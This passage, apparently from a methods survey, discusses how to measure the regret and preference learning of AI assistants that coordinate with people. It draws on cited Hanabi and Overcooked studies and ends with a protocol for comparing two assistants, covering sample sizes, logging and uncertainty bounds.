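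This reduced regret during people's own rounds more than teaching without such messages did. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations, so about 59% of people would do better with the messages if individual differences are normally distributed. The difference from a simpler message that summarised the robot's average belief was only 0.07 standard deviations and was not significant. The robot's final knowledge was significantly better than with the simpler message, but that measure also includes what the second teacher taught.

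Their regret averages over every preference the robot still considers possible. Suppose regret is the squared distance from the right spot, and the robot thinks the cup is equally likely to belong there or 2 cm away. The average is ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2. A robot that put the cup halfway between the two spots would have a regret of only 1. An evaluator should therefore state whether the regret describes the robot's belief or its action.

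Assigned preferences make regret easy to calculate, but they leave out the person's own taste. A participant may misunderstand the picture, or not care about an error that the reward function penalises heavily. The preference also stays fixed unless the evaluator changes it. These studies measure how well a robot learns a goal that someone has been given, which may be easier than learning one they have never put into words.

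Asking people to state their own preferences in advance keeps their taste but adds reporting errors. If someone misstates where they want one of ten dishes, an assistant that puts all ten where they really want them has a measured regret of 1, while one that follows the description has a measured regret of 0.

### Inferring a preference from corrections and choices

The evaluator can also estimate θ from recorded behaviour, using the kind of formula that assistants use to update their beliefs, p(a | s, θ). The evaluator finds the values of θ that best explain the behaviour, computes the best policy for those values, and scores the assistant against that policy.

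In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023), ten people corrected a robot's movements. For each task, they gave one set of corrections for each of three assigned preferences. Because the researchers had shown each person the desired movement, they could compare the inferred θ with the true one. One inference method, Double MH, produced a more accurate θ and robot movements closer to what the person had been asked to teach.

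The probability of a correction depends on what else the person could have done, and the evaluator has to guess which alternatives they considered. If someone picks toast over cereal without noticing the eggs, an evaluator who assumes they saw all three will conclude that they like toast better than eggs. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) measured the regret such mistakes cause, relative to the policy learned under the right assumption. That regret can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to make the robot more confident in the true preference.

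A person may also correct something that the reward formula can't express, such as noise when the formula covers only speed and distance. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) tested a method for this problem on four tasks with real users. The method had significantly lower regret than the standard one on the two tasks where corrections didn't fit the formula, and about the same regret on the other two. An evaluator's formula can also omit things like noise, in which case making the robot quieter doesn't improve its score.

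The instructions people receive also affect their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people were taught to compute a path's regret and use it to compare two paths. If the best score still obtainable falls from 20 points to 17 after a step that earns nothing, that step's regret is 3. Someone who judges paths by the points collected so far might choose differently, even with the same goal. A fitted θ may therefore reflect how people understood the question as well as what they want.

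The evaluation can also be circular, because an assistant that infers θ with the evaluator's own formula will tend to score well even if the formula is wrong. Evaluators can reduce this risk by fitting θ to some of a person's choices and checking whether the fitted θ predicts the rest.

### Replacing the person with a model

An evaluator can reset a model of human play before pairing it with each new assistant, so any number of assistants can be tested on a first encounter. The model is also a fixed partner, so the evaluator can train a best response to it.

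Dizdarević and colleagues built their Hanabi partners by first training networks to imitate recorded players. These networks often failed in situations missing from the recordings, and pairs of them scored zero in 11% to 18% of games. Further training by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the imitated style, cut the share of zero scores to 0.1% or less.

The improved two-player models predicted the human player's exact move 63% of the time in games kept out of training, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the pure imitations. The human move was among the model's four most likely moves 95% of the time. The models also gave hints about as often as people, on 45% and 48% of turns when a hint was available, compared with 47% in the human games. Even with similar averages, the models may not reproduce any individual's habits, which is also a problem with users simulated by language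 models.

Regret with these partners still depends on what the agent is compared with. The Off-Belief agent averages 21.04 points, which is 3.96 below the maximum score but only 1.55 below the 22.59 earned by an agent trained as a best response to imitations of the full set of players. That second agent learned to respond to the imitations rather than to the improved models used in the test, so 1.55 probably understates the regret against a true best response to those models.

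All the recorded players used the same family of conventions, so the models are poor substitutes for someone playing Hanabi for the first time. The models also can't become annoyed or give up. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation would be to have people play with the models, and they leave this to future work. Their rules for entrants are a good precaution for any shared test. Each team registers its evaluation in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games, so it can't tune its agent to the test partners.

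### Asking people to rate their partner

Ratings are the easiest substitute for regret to collect, but they may measure something else. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 241 people each play Hanabi with two of eight types of bot, four games with each type. After each set of four games, players rated statements about teamwork, trust and predictability, and the researchers summed six of the answers to get a teamwork rating.

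The correlation between team score and teamwork rating was 0.35. Excluding a bot that moved at random reduced it to 0.20, so score explained about 4% of the variation in the remaining ratings. Individual ratings are noisy and people use scales differently, so score could still matter when comparing average ratings.

Obvious mistakes seemed to affect what players thought of the bots. Players could press a button whenever they found the bot's last move questionable. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43% came after the bot had played a card that its information showed was unplayable. Bots that more often discarded cards that their information showed were playable also got lower ratings. Siu and colleagues estimate that a one-percentage-point increase in these discards lowers the rating by 9 points out of 35. Apart from the random bot, however, the bots' rates of such discards differed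 by only about half a percentage point, which corresponds to 4.5 rating points.

Off-Belief agents received some of the highest ratings. An Other-Play agent did well with unfamiliar bots but got low ratings from people. These results give some support to aiming for a strong start, provided that people can make sense of the agent's moves. The bots did not learn from one game to the next, so the results are not evidence against adaptation. The analysis left out the first game with each bot, which players knew was a test game, so it can't measure first impressions.

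People often prefer the partner they score best with if the difference is large. In an Overcooked study by Yang and colleagues, 66 people ranked three AI partners. Teams averaged 476.0 points with the paper's own agent and 370.4 and 355.7 with the other two, and 72.7% of people ranked the paper's agent first. That agent tries to predict its partner's intentions, but the result can't show whether people liked that ability or just the higher score.

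### Control and predictability

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, looked for preferences that remain after accounting for score. In an Overcooked experiment, 116 people worked with three versions of the same agent. With the first, they could change settings that encouraged or discouraged delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. With the second, they could see the settings but not change them, and with the third, the settings were hidden. Participants played three rounds with each version in each of two kitchens, then chose a version for a final round.

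At the same score, people rated the controllable version 1.39 points more enjoyable than the version with hidden settings, on a 21-point scale. Each extra dish delivered added 1.23 points, so control raised enjoyment about as much as delivering 1.1 more dishes. Seeing the settings without being able to change them made the agent seem more predictable but not significantly more enjoyable or effective. Most people chose the controllable version for the final round.

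In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one activity and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner, even though participants earned a bonus for each dish. An evaluator who computes regret from dishes alone would count any shortfall as a loss, but these people may have accepted it willingly.

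People in the experiment gave lower ratings when they thought the agent wasn't following its settings, especially if they had chosen the settings themselves. This suggests that an assistant that changes its behaviour without explanation could also get lower ratings, even if the change raises the score. The experiment doesn't show whether adaptation or a strong start is better, because every version used the same trained agent and none learned during the study.

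### Measuring who depends on whom

A team can also score well because the person does most of the work. In *Who is Helping Whom?* (2026; preprint 2025), Biswas, Palod and colleagues count how often one player's action makes a later action by the other possible, such as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. They call such a pair of actions *constructive* if the object ends up contributing to the goal and the players don't just pass it back and forth.

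Four agents, including those trained by Fictitious Co-Play and Hidden-Utility Self-Play, played with 36 people in two Overcooked kitchens. The correlation between score and constructive pairs was 0.81 in Forced Coordination, where neither player can make soup alone, but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where each player can work independently.

The first kitchen's layout partly explains the high correlation. Teams with an agent called COLE averaged 56.9 points and 11.4 constructive pairs there. If a soup is worth 20 points, as is usual in this game, that is four pairs per soup, the number needed to pass three onions and a dish across the counter. The count therefore provides little information beyond the score in this kitchen. It is more informative in Counter Circuit, where the same agent's teams averaged 76.2 points but only 1.9 constructive pairs.

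People in Counter Circuit often put down objects that their partner could have used, but the agents ignored between 70% and 98% of these objects. Some may not have been offers, since a cook might put down an onion just to free their hands. A second test avoided this ambiguity by using a scripted partner that only placed onions on the counter for the agent to cook. COLE ignored 89% of the onions, while the agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play and Hidden-Utility Self-Play ignored all of them and earned no points.

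These results favour adaptation, at least within an episode, because an agent with a decent average score can be useless to someone who wants to divide the work. But when Biswas and colleagues added a training reward for constructive pairs, the agents cooperated more while their scores stayed about the same. The extra cooperation would be worthwhile only if people value it for its own sake.

### A protocol for comparing two assistants

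Many studies are too short to show learning across encounters. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), for example, 73 people played one episode with each of six agents. That is enough to compare first scores, but measuring regret requires repeated encounters with the same agent. A feasible study would give each person one practice round alone, then six encounters with each of two assistants, which takes 65 minutes at five minutes per round. The evaluator should report regret over those six encounters and not extrapolate to months of use.

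The evaluator could test the method of inference by adding an encounter in which the person is assigned a preference. If the evaluator can't recover this known θ from the person's corrections, estimates of that person's own preferences are unreliable too. Asking people about their preferences before the first encounter and after the last helps to detect drift. If the two answers differ, the evaluator can calculate regret with each.

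Half the participants should start with each assistant. The comparison of first impressions should use only the first assistant each person meets, but the comparison of regret can use both, so it needs fewer people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, a study needs about 90 people if everyone uses both assistants, or about 350 if each person uses only one. This assumes that a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5 and that using the first assistant doesn't affect results with the second. With 90 people, the first-impression comparison has 45 people per assistant and can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger.

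With more than two assistants, the evaluator also has to balance which one comes directly before which. Mirenzi and Admoni used a Williams design for this. For four assistants, the orders could be ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each assistant then appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once. The number of participants should be a multiple of four.

**What to log.** The records should include:

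- every state and action, with times, so that others can recompute regret with a different θ or comparator
- every correction and question, and how long each took the person
- time spent waiting for the assistant
- which trained copy of the assistant the person used, if there are several
- moves that the person marked as questionable
- ratings after the first and last encounters with each assistant
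- which assistant the person chooses for an optional final round

People should rate a partner before they learn anything about its identity. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) tested two rating scales with data from 409 people. It told Hanabi players whether their partner was human or artificial after they had played but before they gave ratings, so the information could affect their ratings but not their play. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) plans to identify agents only by colour and ask people how much the best and worst partners affected their score. The evaluator can then compare these answers with the actual scores.

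**Uncertainty in the comparator.** Using a single best guess about θ can make regret look far more certain than it is. Suppose a person seldom corrects anything, and their few choices leave a 70% chance that they want ten dishes on the top shelf and a 30% chance that they want them on the bottom. If the robot put all ten on the top shelf, regret is 0 under the most likely preference, but its average over both possibilities is 3 and its 90th percentile is 10.

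Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide a way to calculate such limits. They draw many possible reward functions from the distribution that fits a person's demonstrations. For each one, they compute

normalised regret = (best policy's value − robot's value) / (best policy's value − random policy's value)

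and then sort the results. With 100 independent draws, the 90th smallest result estimates the 90th percentile, but it could be too low by chance. The 96th smallest is above the true 90th percentile with at least 95% confidence. In a small simulated grid, these upper limits were close to zero after five or six demonstrations and were almost always above the true regret. The method assumes that the model of human behaviour is right, so an evaluator should repeat the calculation with other plausible models.

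The evaluator must also allow for variation between people. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) calculated its standard errors over 35 trials from only seven people. As with simulated partners, more trials with the same person can't make up for having few people. Resampling whole people, and drawing a new θ for each of them every time, accounts for both the variation between people and the uncertainty about each person's θ.

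To compare two assistants' regret, the evaluator should subtract one assistant's return from the other's directly, because the comparator's return cancels out of the difference. If the best response to a person would earn between 40 and 50 points, and A earned 30 and B earned 35, then A's regret is between 10 and 20 and B's is between 5 and 15. The ranges overlap, but A's regret is always 5 points higher. If θ is also uncertain, the evaluator has to recalculate both assistants' returns for every sampled θ, because a different preference can change which assistant served the person better.
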